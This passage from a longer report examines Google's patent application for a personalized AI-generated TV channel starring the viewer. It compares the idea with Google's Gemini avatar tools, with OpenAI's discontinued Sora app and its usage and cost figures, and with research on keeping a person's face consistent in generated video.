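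Nvidia's filing could also plausibly be the patent on AI-customized video cited in Google's rejection, which Barmack doesn't identify. Applications are usually published 18 months after their earliest filing date, so Nvidia probably first filed around June 2024, eleven months before Google. Under US law, someone else's application counts as prior art from the day it is filed, as long as the patent office later publishes it. Nvidia's application could therefore count against Google's even if a search of everything public in May 2025 would have found nothing like My Channel.

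A patent for Google wouldn't remove this problem, because a patent doesn't give its owner permission to use the invention. If running My Channel involved every step of one of Nvidia's claims, Google would still need to license Nvidia's patent or successfully challenge it.

### The patent on videos from text

US patent 12,279,023, granted in spring 2025, is about personalized videos made from text, though its claims are less similar to Google's idea than its title suggests. Prosecution Insights' *Generating Personalized Videos from Textual Information* (2026) describes a follow-on application filed on 7 April 2025 and lists the owner as unknown. The examiner regards the claims in that application as the same invention with small differences.

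In the follow-on application, a user types a description of an action involving a particular device, and software generates a video of a character performing it. The software also uses information about how to depict the character, such as how realistic it should be. The granted patent's claims add a step in which the software obtains an indication of the user's preference. A company might use this to show customers how to descale a coffee machine, with a cartoon character for one customer and a lifelike one for another.

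My Channel would start from the viewer's history and could make a video that nobody had asked for, whereas under these claims the user writes the request. The character also doesn't have to be the user. A romantic comedy about John would probably fall outside the claims unless John had asked for it and the plot depended on his use of some device.

The examiner, Dominic Saltarelli, withdrew his earlier objections about novelty and obviousness after the applicant argued against them. He wrote that there was little prior art on making personalized videos from a typed prompt when the inventors filed, and cited an older patent that only hinted at such a feature as a future possibility. The filing date explains much of the difference between this outcome and Google's. By May 2025, several companies were selling text-to-video models to the public, and an examiner could find far more examples of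 AI-customized video.

Saltarelli still issued a final rejection on 12 March 2026, on the separate ground of double patenting. The rule against double patenting stops an owner from using a second patent to protect one invention for longer, or from selling the two patents to different companies that could each sue the same people. Owners usually overcome the objection by filing a terminal disclaimer, which is mostly paperwork. The owner agrees that the later patent will expire with the earlier one and will be enforceable only while both have the same owner. Roku received the same objection in its first round and filed a disclaimer, and Wu withdrew the objection. Google's final rejection, issued within a week of Saltarelli's, is more serious because it concerns the substance of the claims.

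### What the filings reveal about the companies' plans

Nvidia's patent shows how little a filing may reveal about a company's plans. Nvidia mostly sells chips and software to other companies and has no television service to run a personal channel on. The patent makes more sense as protection for a tool it could offer streaming companies, or as something to bargain with. A story generator would suit Roku's business better, because Roku controls what appears on millions of televisions, but its application doesn't commit it to building one any more than Google's does.

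Surveys of inventors give a rough idea of how often patents are used. For *Inventors and invention processes in Europe* (2007), Giuri, Mariani and colleagues surveyed the inventors of about 9,000 European patents from the 1990s. The owners made no commercial use of about 36 percent of the patents. They held roughly half of those to block competitors and left the rest idle. The survey covered only granted patents, so an application under final rejection should be less likely to lead to commercial use.

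Companies themselves also cite blocking as a major reason for patenting. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed managers of research laboratories at US manufacturers for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). Among those who had applied for patents on products, 96 percent wanted to prevent copying, 82 percent wanted to stop others from patenting related inventions, and nearly 60 percent wanted to avoid lawsuits. Only about 6 percent mentioned measuring their employees' performance.

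Heer's suggestion that some filings exist to secure bonuses is compatible with that last figure, because the survey asked why companies file and Heer was writing about employees. An engineer may write up an idea because the company pays for each one its lawyers accept, and the lawyers may accept it because they want to keep Nvidia or Roku out of the area. The survey is from the 1990s and covered manufacturers, so it's only a loose guide to Google.

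An applicant can keep an application secret by asking to withdraw it more than four weeks before the planned publication date, which gave Google until about 22 October to withdraw My Channel. If the final rejection came in September, Google knew before that deadline that it might never get a patent, yet it let publication go ahead. Perhaps Google still wants the patent, or wants the document on record so that nobody else can patent the idea. It's at least as likely that nobody reconsidered one application among hundreds.

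Applications abroad would be much better evidence of commitment than a request for continued examination before the March deadline, since pursuing a patent in many countries can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A request for continued examination requires a fee and a few hours of a lawyer's time, and large companies routinely file such requests for inventions they may never build. Google had until 13 May 2026 to apply abroad and keep its original filing date.

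## Google's existing tools for putting yourself in a video

Google's products are better evidence than its patent filings of what it is willing to launch. Since May 2026, Google has let people record avatars of themselves and put them into short AI-generated videos. The avatars work in the app for Gemini, Google's AI assistant, in YouTube Shorts, and in Google Vids, a video editor aimed mainly at workplaces. Google has also put a video generator on some televisions. My Channel could reuse much of this, but these tools only make a video when the user asks for one.

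### The model behind the avatars

The avatars run on Gemini Omni, a model that accepts text, images and video in one request and produces video with sound. Google introduced it on 19 May 2026, about a year after filing the My Channel application. Omni has since replaced Veo in the Gemini app.

At launch, Omni made clips of up to ten seconds. According to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*, Google said that the model could make longer clips, but that the company chose the limit to make the tool easier to offer to a mass audience. An update in August let users extend a clip in ten-second steps up to 40 seconds. iPhone in Canada's *Gemini Omni Can Now Direct AI Video and Finish in 4K* (2026) says the model now uses up to ten seconds of earlier footage to continue a scene, instead of only the last second. That should help with faces, because if John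 turned away from the camera in the final second, the older version had only footage of the back of his head.

The November update, Omni 1.2 Flash, raised the maximum clip length to 15 seconds, and *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a 30 percent price cut. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that users can request any whole number of seconds from three to 15. Google also promises that characters and props will change less from shot to shot, which a series about the same person would need. A ten-minute episode would still take 40 clips of the maximum length, and joining them into a story would be a separate difficulty.

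Google was more cautious about voices. *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes speech editing in videos as still being tested, except for avatars. This is probably because someone who records an avatar has agreed to have their voice imitated, while a person talking in an uploaded video may not have.

### Recording a face and a voice

To make an avatar in the Gemini app, a user picks "Avatar" on a computer, scans a code with a phone and uses the phone to record themselves. According to Chrome Unboxed, a site that covers Google's software and laptops, the recording has two short stages in which the user holds the phone at eye level and records their face from a few angles, then reads random phrases and numbers aloud.

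The random phrases make it harder to create an avatar of someone else without their permission. Footage of a person at a wedding, for example, wouldn't show them turning their head on request or reading out a new set of numbers. Google's help pages say the recordings are used to verify that a real person is giving permission for their own avatar.

Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* also asks for a quiet room with no other voices, a background without people or pictures of faces, and no hats or sunglasses. The account owner must be at least 18, must do the recording in person and must not let a child do it. A living room in the evening would not meet most of these conditions, so if Google ever built a voice from commands spoken to a television, it would be accepting recordings that its avatar tool rejects.

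A tester at Android Authority, a news site about Android phones, found the clone "shockingly similar" and its voice convincing. The tester thought the clip still looked like AI, but wasn't sure their own mother would notice. This is one person's impression of a few short clips, but it may point to a slight problem for My Channel, because its main viewers would be watching themselves and would be the people most likely to notice.

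Once the avatar exists, the user can put it in a prompt by typing @ and a username. One of Google's suggestions is to write a story in which the user "is the main character, facing a dragon". The patent application has a very similar sample prompt, in which the user "will play the protagonist", but Google's server writes that prompt for the user.

### Shorts, Gemini and Vids

YouTube offers avatars to adults who have their own channel. They can describe a scene from scratch or start from a Short they are watching. On eligible Shorts, the viewer taps "Remix", then "Reimagine", then "Add me to this scene", and YouTube generates a version with the viewer's avatar in it. PPC Land reports that a remix can use up to ten seconds of the original.

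Of Google's products, this is the closest to the application's cricket example. A fan who has just watched highlights of Player 1 could add themselves to the video in three taps, if the uploader allows remixing. The tool draws on what the fan has watched, but only on that one video. My Channel would write a new scene without requiring any taps.

YouTube links each remix back to the original video and lets the uploader turn off video remixing, which also deletes existing remixes. My Channel would follow the "style and format" of a viewer's most-watched titles, but none of the press reports mentions a link back to those titles or an opt-out for their creators.

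In the Gemini app, avatars at first required a paid plan. By 31 October, Google no longer required one to create an avatar. However, Oberoi reports that the app offered Google's newest video model, Omni 1.2 Flash, only to subscribers of AI Ultra, the most expensive plan, while people without a subscription could try at least part of it in Flow and Vids.

At the end of October, Google also let people share their Gemini avatars. *Google makes Gemini's AI avatars social* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes how friends can tag one another in prompts and make pictures and videos that include the whole group. Friends who might not watch a film starring only John would probably watch one that they also appear in. The patent application, as reported, puts only the viewer in the lead, so the product goes further than the application in this respect.

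Vids has a more practical purpose. A user types a message and the avatar delivers it (Luk, 2026, *Create, edit and star in videos with two Google Vids updates*). In another announcement, the same product manager suggests making welcome messages for new customers and rough versions of commercials, and says Vids has more than seven million users a month (Luk, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Omni Flash in Google Vids*). Employers can switch avatars off for their staff.

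Vids avatars began in July as a paid feature, and in November Google opened them to everyone with a personal account who met the age and region limits. According to *Google Vids now lets you create a personal avatar at no cost* (McNeal, 2026), Google had announced the change at the beginning of the month and postponed it a day later without explanation. Google (2026) confirmed the free version on 17 November, and the patent office happened to publish the My Channel application two days later.

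*Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Vids also began letting users turn an uploaded photo into an avatar that month. A photo is much weaker evidence than a live recording that the person shown has given permission, because most people have hundreds of photos of other people. McNeal writes that Google restricts personal avatars to the account holder's own likeness, but that rule is easier to enforce when the account holder has to sit in front of a camera.

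Access also depends on where people live. When Google brought the avatars to Vids in July, it offered them only in English and excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom (*Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar*, 2026). The Gemini app had the same restrictions in June.

### Labels on the finished clips

Every Omni clip carries SynthID, an invisible watermark that software can detect. Anyone can check a clip for it in the Gemini app, Chrome or Google Search. On YouTube, avatar videos also get a visible watermark and a C2PA label, a signed record of the file's origin that other websites can read.

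These labels mostly protect people other than the one who made the clip. If John sends a colleague a video of himself conducting an orchestra, the colleague may need to be told that it never happened. The cricket film would be harder to label usefully. The fan would know that he had not been in the stadium, but he might not know whether Player 1 had really hit that shot, and a watermark applies to the whole clip and doesn't show which shots were invented.

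### What Google does with the recordings

Google stores a recording made for Gemini or Flow in the user's Google Account, and one made on YouTube with the user's YouTube channel. Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* says the company uses the recordings to generate content and, sometimes with the help of human reviewers, for safety and security. The second use is fairly broad, since it includes improving "AI safety" across Google's services.

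Google also promises not to sell the recordings or use them to identify anyone. It doesn't train its generative models on them, "except to address abuse or harm". It can still share the data with other companies as far as its general privacy policy permits. Google adds that some jurisdictions may treat the data as biometric, which can bring further legal duties.

The rules are looser for what people make with their avatars. Under the privacy notice for YouTube's AI features, Google may collect prompts and finished clips and use them to improve its products and its machine learning. Human reviewers, some of whom work for other companies, look at this material after Google has disconnected it from the user's account. Disconnecting it protects the user reasonably well when the material is a line of text, but much less when it is a video that shows the user's face.

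It isn't clear which rules apply to a finished avatar video. The promise about training mentions only "your recordings", and a finished video is an output, which the notice lets Google use for machine learning. But the notice also has a narrower list of purposes for data "generated from your recordings", and an avatar video seems to fit that description too. Someone who agreed to be recorded because of the promise could easily assume that it covered the videos.

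Gemini has a similar split. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its accompanying answers say that Google can use people's chats and uploads to train its models when a setting called Keep Activity is on. Reviewers see some of the chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. With the setting off, Google normally keeps new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback.

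Users can delete an avatar in a few steps in their account settings. Google then removes the face and voice recordings from its systems, and nobody can make anything new with that avatar. Videos the user has already published stay up. To remove everything, someone who has used avatars in both Gemini and YouTube has to delete each avatar separately and then find and delete the videos.

Google also deletes recordings automatically if the user doesn't use or access them for three years. That is a sensible safeguard for a tool people have to open. But if a channel made a new film every week, the server would keep using the recording, so the three years might never start, even if John had stopped watching long ago. To prevent this, Google would need to count from the last time he watched.

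### AI video on the television

Google added AI image and video generation to its television software, Google TV, on 29 April 2026, three weeks before it introduced Omni. *Enjoy new ways to create, search and stream on Google TV* (DelGaudio and Chaula, 2026) explains that people can open a Gemini tab, choose "Create" and describe what they want, and that Nano Banana, Google's image generator, makes the pictures and Veo makes the videos. The feature came first to TCL televisions in the United States.

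The announcement presents it as a family game. One suggested request is "Make my grandfather moonwalk in space", and Veo can also add movement to an existing picture. The grandfather doesn't have to record anything or be present. This is closer to the patent application than the avatars are, because the application also describes building a character from photos. Google's privacy notice asks Gemini users to get permission before they use other people's faces, but it relies on the users to do so.

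In the same announcement, Google said it planned to add a row called "Short videos for you" to the home screen of American TVs that summer. The row would be a personalized feed of existing clips, starting with YouTube Shorts. My Channel would instead generate new videos based on the viewer's tastes, which the video-making tool Google planned for the television would not do.

Flow TV, Google's showcase of AI-made clips, looks more like a channel than any of these tools do. Google launched it in May 2025, a week after filing the My Channel application. Google said filmmakers and other creative people made the clips by writing prompts for two versions of Veo.

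Google filed for a patent on a channel built from viewers' data in the same month that it opened Flow TV, a set of channels that, by its own account, did not use that data. The application should not be treated as the company's plan for AI television, because the service it launched worked in nearly the opposite way. However, Flow TV was also an advertisement for a filmmaking tool, so Google had little reason to personalize it.

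### What Google would have to add

| | Who starts a video | Role of viewing history | Source of the likeness | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Channel, as reported | The viewer or a schedule | Goes into the prompt | Photos or videos, and probably voice commands | A server can insert them into the video |
| Gemini avatar | The user, with a prompt | No automatic role in videos | Face and voice recorded for the avatar | None in the clip |
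| YouTube avatar | The user, with a prompt or a Short | Only the Short that the user picks | Face and voice recorded for the avatar | Between Shorts in the feed |
| Vids avatar | The user, with a script or prompt | None | A recording made for the avatar, or an uploaded photo | None in the clip |
| Google TV's "Create" | The viewer, with a request | None | Family photos | None in the clip |
| Flow TV | Filmmakers, in advance | None | No likeness of the viewer | None in the clip |

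Viewing history is probably the easiest gap to close. Gemini's optional Personal Intelligence feature already lets eligible users connect some of their Google apps so that the assistant can tailor its answers, and Google's privacy notice lists YouTube history among the information Gemini may collect from other services. *Google expands personalized intelligence to Gemini app image creation* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Google extended this kind of personalization to pictures in June. Extending it to video would mean having a language model turn information about John into a prompt for Omni, and both models are already in the same app.

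Adding advertising would be more a commercial decision than a technical one. Google already sells ad stitching to broadcasters and streaming services, and it shows ads between Shorts, including those made with avatars. PPC Land reports that Google has also planned to put Omni into Asset Studio, its tool for making ads. One model could then produce both the show and the commercial. But Google tells Gemini users that it doesn't use their chats to show them ads and would tell them if that changed. A channel funded by targeted advertising would be hard to add to the Gemini app without raising doubts about that promise. It would surprise people less on YouTube, where they expect ads.

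The marketing for Vids also includes a version of the testing that Barmack feared. Luk recommends that businesses use Omni to make several variations of a video and find out which one "resonates best with your audience". In this case, a marketer compares the variations, and the audience is a group of customers rather than one person at home.

The hardest step is starting a video that nobody has asked for. At present, by requesting a video, users show that they want it and agree to appear in that particular scene. They also know roughly what to expect, because they wrote the prompt. If the server writes the prompt instead, a viewer might turn on the television and find himself in a love scene with a stranger, or in a car crash a month after he was in a real one.

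Google's current terms don't fit that arrangement well. They permit the company to use recordings to let "you" generate new content, and Google tells people that they control where their avatar is used. Google could reconcile the films with this wording by treating switching on My Channel as a standing request for them. A better version would show John a title and a one-line plot before generating anything, which would also save the cost of making films he didn't want.

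## OpenAI's Sora app and its user likenesses

OpenAI's Sora was a large public trial of an app that puts its users into AI-generated videos. OpenAI released it for the iPhone on 30 September 2025 and closed it less than seven months later. Users typed a prompt, received a ten-second clip with sound, and could post it to a swipeable feed like TikTok's. The main novelty was the "cameo", a reusable likeness that people could put into their own videos and lend to friends.

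OpenAI had some reason to expect cameos to be popular. In March 2025, ChatGPT's new image generator attracted 100 million users in a week. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, attributed this to people's love of personalized pictures of themselves, their friends and their families. On the day the Sora app launched, he guessed that OpenAI wanted to repeat that success with video. *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI's launch announcement, says testers overwhelmingly named cameos as what made the app "feel different and fun to use".

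### Recording and lending a cameo

To make a cameo, a user recorded a short video in the app while following instructions. The recording captured the person's face and voice and made impersonation harder, much as Google's random phrases do for its avatars. At launch, Sora also refused photos with people in them, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025).

OpenAI chose to require the recording, although the technology could work without it. The company said its model could take a video of any person, animal or object and insert that subject into a new scene. *Dream machine* (2026), a study of AI and the creative economy, describes a cameo as a likeness of yourself, a friend "or anyone you had a clip of". That description fits the model's abilities better than the app's rules.

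People decided who else could use their cameo and could withdraw permission at any time. The app notified them when someone used it and let them approve the result, Axios reported. They could also see every video that included them, even a friend's unposted draft, and remove any they disliked. Teenagers had stricter cameo settings and a daily limit on how many videos the feed showed them, though parents could lift the limit. Within a week of the launch, OpenAI also let people write rules for their cameos, such as a ban on political videos.

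These controls applied only within the app. Broderick and Bumas point out in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since* that users could easily repost their clips on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, and that every repost was free publicity for Sora. If John withdrew permission from a friend, the app could remove the friend's video of him, but not any copy reposted on TikTok.

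OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters" after Cameo, a company that sells personal video messages from celebrities, sued over the name.

### How many people used Sora

Sora reached a million downloads in five days, faster than ChatGPT had, although people needed an invitation and an iPhone. Its later record is weaker and harder to establish. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* and Broderick and Bumas both used estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures, but their figures for December differ by a million.

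| Downloads, iPhone and Android | Neowin | Broderick and Bumas |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of October 2025 | 3.0 million | 2.7 million |
| November 2025 | 3.2 million | 3.3 million |
| December 2025 | 2.2 million | 3.2 million |
| January 2026 | 1.2 million | – |

The Android release in early November partly hid the decline. By Broderick and Bumas's figures, iPhone downloads fell from 2.7 million in the first month to 1.9 million in November and 1.5 million in December. TikTok had more than 18 million downloads that December, even though most people who want it presumably already have it.

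Downloads usually fall after a hit launch, so whether people came back matters more. Sora peaked at a million daily users and eventually dropped below 500,000, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized by the video game news site Kotaku. The blogger Dailey cites an estimate of 750,000 daily users in December from the analytics firm Similarweb. He also cites an estimate from another firm, Sensor Tower, that people spent 13 minutes a day on Sora, compared with 90 on TikTok.

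The retention figures are much worse. RCTV's *Sora Is Gone. Here's What the Numbers Actually Mean* (2026), an article in a newsletter on AI video, reports that 2 percent of new users were still using the app after seven days and 1 percent after 30. These figures come from an investor who was citing Sensor Tower.

The retention figures are hard to reconcile with the Journal's count of daily users. By the end of January, people had downloaded Sora about 9.6 million times. If 1 percent of them had opened it on a typical day, it would have had roughly 100,000 daily users, plus some newcomers. The retention figures may describe only an early group of users, or the Journal may have also counted people on Sora's website. But even half a million daily users is only about one for every 20 downloads, so most people who tried the app didn't make a habit of it.

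There seems to be no public figure for the share of Sora videos that starred users. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026), a study of the environmental cost of AI video, reports that OpenAI never disclosed how many videos Sora made. The researchers collected 3.3 million videos from Sora's public feed over 54 days between February and April 2026, about 61,000 a day, but didn't count how many showed users. About three quarters of the clips lasted five seconds, half the app's usual length, so many probably came from an older web version of Sora that had no cameos.

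People may have loved their cameos and tired of everything else in the feed, or they may have made one video of themselves and never wanted another. The download figures are consistent with both, which is a serious gap if Sora is used as evidence about My Channel.

Some early evidence suggests that friends contributed to the app's appeal. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, an analysis in a newsletter on the technology business, corrects the newsletter's initial underestimate of the app. It attributes the early appeal to cameos of people the viewer knew and to funny clips that looked real. The analysis dates from the first week or so, when the novelty was greatest. Broderick and Bumas found that the most successful reposts of Sora clips on other platforms also dated from the first week or two.

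### Dead celebrities and other misuse

The best-known abuses involved people who had never recorded a cameo. OpenAI required consent from living people, but at first it let users generate historical figures, including dead celebrities. NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers "doing outlandish things" and says that OpenAI acted only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union. According to Torre News, OpenAI also restricted depictions of Michael Jackson under this pressure.

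On 16 October 2025, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request and said other estates could ask for the same. This left the dead with weaker protection than the living, because nobody could use a living person's cameo without permission, whereas an estate had to find out about the videos and object.

*Dream machine* notes, citing The Guardian, that violent and racist videos also appeared within days of the launch. Users copied characters from *Dragon Ball Z* and *SpongeBob*, and some made Pixar-style versions of the September 11 attacks and the killing of George Floyd. Disney, which owns Pixar, nevertheless agreed in December to license more than 200 characters to Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Broderick and Bumas predicted that users would misuse the licensed characters too.

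Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organization Witness, thinks the damage will outlast the app. In comments to The Verge, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he argues that Sora made it normal for people to be unsure of what they see, whether it is casual comedy or "conflict footage from Iran". This harm depends on clips reaching people who don't know where they came from. A film that stayed on John's television would cause much less of it, although John could still film the screen with his phone and share the recording.

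### Why OpenAI closed it

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was "saying goodbye" to the app (AP, 2026). The decision seems to have come quickly, because the company had published a post about using Sora the day before. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the closing date for the app and website, and 24 September for the service that let other companies build on the model. OpenAI also promised to permanently delete users' Sora data, presumably including the cameo recordings, after a last chance to export it.

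OpenAI also dropped a plan to put video generation in ChatGPT. The Disney deal ended before any money changed hands, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

OpenAI's stated reason was that it needed its computing power for other things. In CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, a spokesperson mentions the company's focus and growing demand for computing power, and says the Sora researchers will continue to work on simulating the physical world to advance robotics. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he loved Sora, but that OpenAI needed to concentrate its computing power on "automated researchers and companies".

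Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that Altman became hooked on TikTok while researching it for Sora. The article's summary attributes Sora's closure to compute, though its July headline adds that OpenAI killed Sora "for the same reason" Altman deleted TikTok. People spent 13 minutes a day on Sora, so addiction would be an odd reason to close it.

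Outsiders mostly accept the compute explanation and add other reasons. The Decoder, a German AI news site, writes that in the Journal's account the decisive factor was competition from Anthropic, which led OpenAI to move compute to coding, business products and AI agents. The Journal also reported copyright trouble and worries inside OpenAI that low-quality videos would hurt its brand. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) links the closure to a possible stock market listing, ahead of which OpenAI was likely to cut unprofitable and energy-intensive products first. Industry sources told The Verge that Sora's model had fallen behind its rivals.

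Commentators disagree about whether money or compute was the main reason OpenAI shut Sora down. Boing Boing thinks OpenAI realized that Sora would never be profitable, while Tangermann, in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down*, takes the Journal's report to mean that the reason was a shortage of computing resources, not the bills. The two explanations overlap. A chip that makes free videos can't serve a paying business customer at the same time, so a shortage of chips makes an unprofitable app more expensive to keep. OpenAI didn't mention the falling number of users in its statements, but the decline must have made the choice easier.

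In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI planned to bring Sora back. *Hace siete meses, OpenAI mató su IA de generación de vídeo* ("Seven months ago, OpenAI killed its video generation AI") (Alcolea, 2026) describes the new version as a tool for Hollywood. Film studios can pay for each video, and they don't need a feed or cameos of users.

### What it cost to run

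The Journal reported that Sora lost roughly $1 million a day. This is the most credible figure for the app's finances, but it comes from one unnamed person "familiar with the matter". With between half a million and a million daily users, the loss would be $1 to $2 per user per day. At that rate, a user who came every day would have cost OpenAI $30 to $60 a month, more than most people pay for a streaming service.

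RCTV gives a far higher figure, an estimated cost of $15 million a day at the peak. The Journal's figure is a loss, so the two needn't match, but RCTV's estimate looks too high. A month after the launch, OpenAI began selling extra videos at $4 for ten. At that price, $15 million would have bought more than 37 videos a day for each of the million daily users at the peak. The estimate could be right only if people made an enormous number of videos or OpenAI sold them far below cost. Selling far below cost is possible, since Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, called the app's economics "completely unsustainable" when he announced the price.

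RCTV also reports that the app earned $2.1 million from purchases in its lifetime, which would have covered about two days of the losses the Journal reported. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, explains that most of Sora's revenue came instead from ChatGPT subscribers, who paid $20 or $200 a month and got longer or sharper videos as part of the plan. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of them subscribed for the videos.

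### How much of this applies to My Channel

Sora's closure is weak evidence about demand for a channel like Google's, because OpenAI had more profitable uses for the same chips. The fall in use is better evidence, but it concerns making videos rather than watching them. RCTV argues that people turn to AI video for a particular project and don't need it often enough to form a habit. That may well be true of making videos, since most people run out of ideas for a clip of themselves fairly soon. My Channel would write the prompts, so its audience would only have to want to watch television, as many people do every evening.

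Google would also start with an audience. *Why Sora failed* (2026), by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, argues that OpenAI was competing with rivals that already owned large video platforms, including Google with YouTube. Google could add a row to a screen people already use, so it wouldn't have to persuade them to open a new app, as OpenAI did with Sora.

The social side of Sora counts against My Channel. If Stratechery was right about the early appeal, people enjoyed seeing what their friends did with one another's faces. Part of the fun of watching yourself moonwalk is that a colleague thought of it. A server would make John's film for him alone, with no friend to think up the joke, and Sora lost most of its users even with their friends involved. The 13 minutes a day that people spent on Sora are also discouraging, because they could watch its feed without making anything.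 OpenAI said it wasn't trying to maximize time in the feed, but that can hardly explain the whole gap with TikTok.

Google should expect an initial burst of curiosity about My Channel. A million people downloaded Sora in five days, but that was a poor predictor of how many would still be using it in March. If Google tested My Channel, it would learn more from how many people watched a third or fourth film about themselves than from how many watched the first.

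My Channel would also be expensive to run, and its costs would probably be harder to recover than Sora's. Sora lost money on ten-second clips that any number of people could watch, while Google's server would make longer videos for a single viewer. Advertising could pay for some of that, but it would also give Google a reason to keep John watching. In its launch announcement, OpenAI blamed many of the problems with other apps on business models that conflict with users' wellbeing, and said its only plan for making money was to charge for extra videos when demand was high.

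A private channel would also make some kinds of misuse harder to discover. King's family could object to the Sora videos because they were public. If My Channel noticed that John liked documentaries about the civil rights movement and made him a film in which he marched beside King, only John's household would see it, and King's estate would have no way of knowing it existed. Google would have to block such films before its server made them.

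## From short clips to a full-length film for one viewer

Sora's clips lasted ten seconds, and a 90-minute film is 540 times as long. To make John the star of one, software has to draw his face correctly, keep it the same through about a thousand cuts, and sustain a plot from beginning to end. Researchers have made the most progress on the face. Cost is the larger obstacle, because at current prices a film for one viewer would cost roughly a thousand times what it could earn from advertising.

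### Putting a face into a shot

Identity-preserving video generation starts with a picture of a person. Training the video model further on each new face would be impractical for a service with millions of users, so newer systems are trained once, on many people, and can then work from a photo of anyone. *HunyuanCustom*, a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes one such system. It came out in May 2025, the same month Google filed the My Channel application, so it gives a fair idea of what engineers could do at the time.

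Tencent's system uses the photo in two ways. First, it adds the photo to the prompt. If the prompt is "A man is playing guitar", the software adds a sentence saying that the man looks like the attached image. LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images, then processes the text and the photo together. The photo is represented as a 24 by 24 grid of 576 image features, each a list of numbers. Because that many features could easily overwhelm a five-word prompt, the engineers put a separator between the text and the features.

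This step only roughly connects the man in the sentence with the man in the photo. According to the paper, LLaVA mainly captures broad properties such as color and shape and often misses the finer details that a likeness depends on.

The second step supplies the detail. A compression program converts the photo into the same compact code that the video model uses for its frames, and the system adds the result as frame −1, just before the video's first frame, frame 0. Because the model processes all the frames together, it can use the photo for every one of them.

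The model could paste the photo into the video, so that John plays the guitar with the same expression as in his passport photo. To discourage this, the engineers gave the photo coordinates diagonally beyond one corner of the frame. A second person's photo becomes frame −2, so such a system could put the cricket fan and Player 1 in one scene. For speech, a separate component feeds the sound into the matching frames so that the lips move with the words.

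Tencent trained the network by flow matching, which is similar to diffusion. The network estimates the difference between the clean video and the noise instead of the noise alone. Tencent split the source videos at every cut and limited training clips to five seconds, so the system had little chance to learn what a person should look like after a cut.

Tencent scored the resemblance with ArcFace, a face recognition program that turns a face into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. The score is the cosine of the angle between the photo's arrow and the arrow for the face in each frame, averaged over all frames. Two identical pictures score 1, and unrelated faces score around 0. Even two real photos of John would score below 1, because lighting, angle and expression change the numbers.

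Tencent generated 100 videos of people with its own system and with each of six others. Its own system averaged 0.627, followed by the commercial model Hailuo at 0.526. VACE had the lowest average, 0.204.

An average like this can hide a bad moment. A five-second clip of 129 frames, the length Tencent used for training, could score 0.7 in most frames but 0.2 in 20 of them. The average would still be 0.62, although John would look like someone else for most of a second. Movement also complicates the comparison, because a face is easier to preserve if it hardly moves, and Hailuo's videos scored 0.94 for movement while Tencent's scored 0.71. *Chronos* (2026), a paper on a more recent system, calls this a basic tension in the field, because systems that focus on likeness often either lose it when the head turns or suppress the movement.

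The Chronos system won both tracks of a 2026 competition in identity-preserving video. It rewrites the prompt, makes still images to guide the video, has several generators produce candidates and picks the best with automatic scores. *Spatial-Temporal Decoupled Reference Conditioning for Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation* (2026) introduces another system, which reached an ArcFace score of 0.631, compared with 0.566 for the older ConsisID. Its test differed from Tencent's, so the similar scores don't mean that the field made no progress in a year.

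Adding a face to an existing model now also takes fairly few resources. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Ecosystem for Open-Domain Customized Video Generation*, did it with only 8 percent more trainable parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They also assembled a million training examples, each with a subject, a text and a video.

### Keeping the same person after a cut

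One good shot is enough to show the cricket fan in the stands, but a 90-minute film with an average shot length of five seconds has 1,080 shots. If only one cut in a hundred produced a visible mistake, John would see about 11 mistakes during the film.

Video models have become much better at making the cuts a script calls for. *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 250 scripts for videos of four or eight seconds with several shots each. Kling 2.6 produced 35 percent of the transitions in the scripts, while its successor Kling 3.0 produced 97 percent. Seedance 2.0, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, came first overall with 79.6 points out of 100. MiniMax H3, which anyone can download, scored 78.9, and Google's Veo 3.1 scored 71.1.

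Faces remained difficult. Seedance scored 78.3 for keeping a face the same from shot to shot, and Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro both scored 57.9. All three scored above 90 for keeping other features of people and objects the same, such as clothing, color and proportions. The face scores come from a different measuring method than the other scores, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain. However, *FilmWorld* (2026), a paper on a system that turns novels into films, also reports lower scores for characters than for objects. On the five easiest of its 15 test novels, the system averaged 82.9 for consistent characters, 92.6 for scenes and 97.2 for objects.

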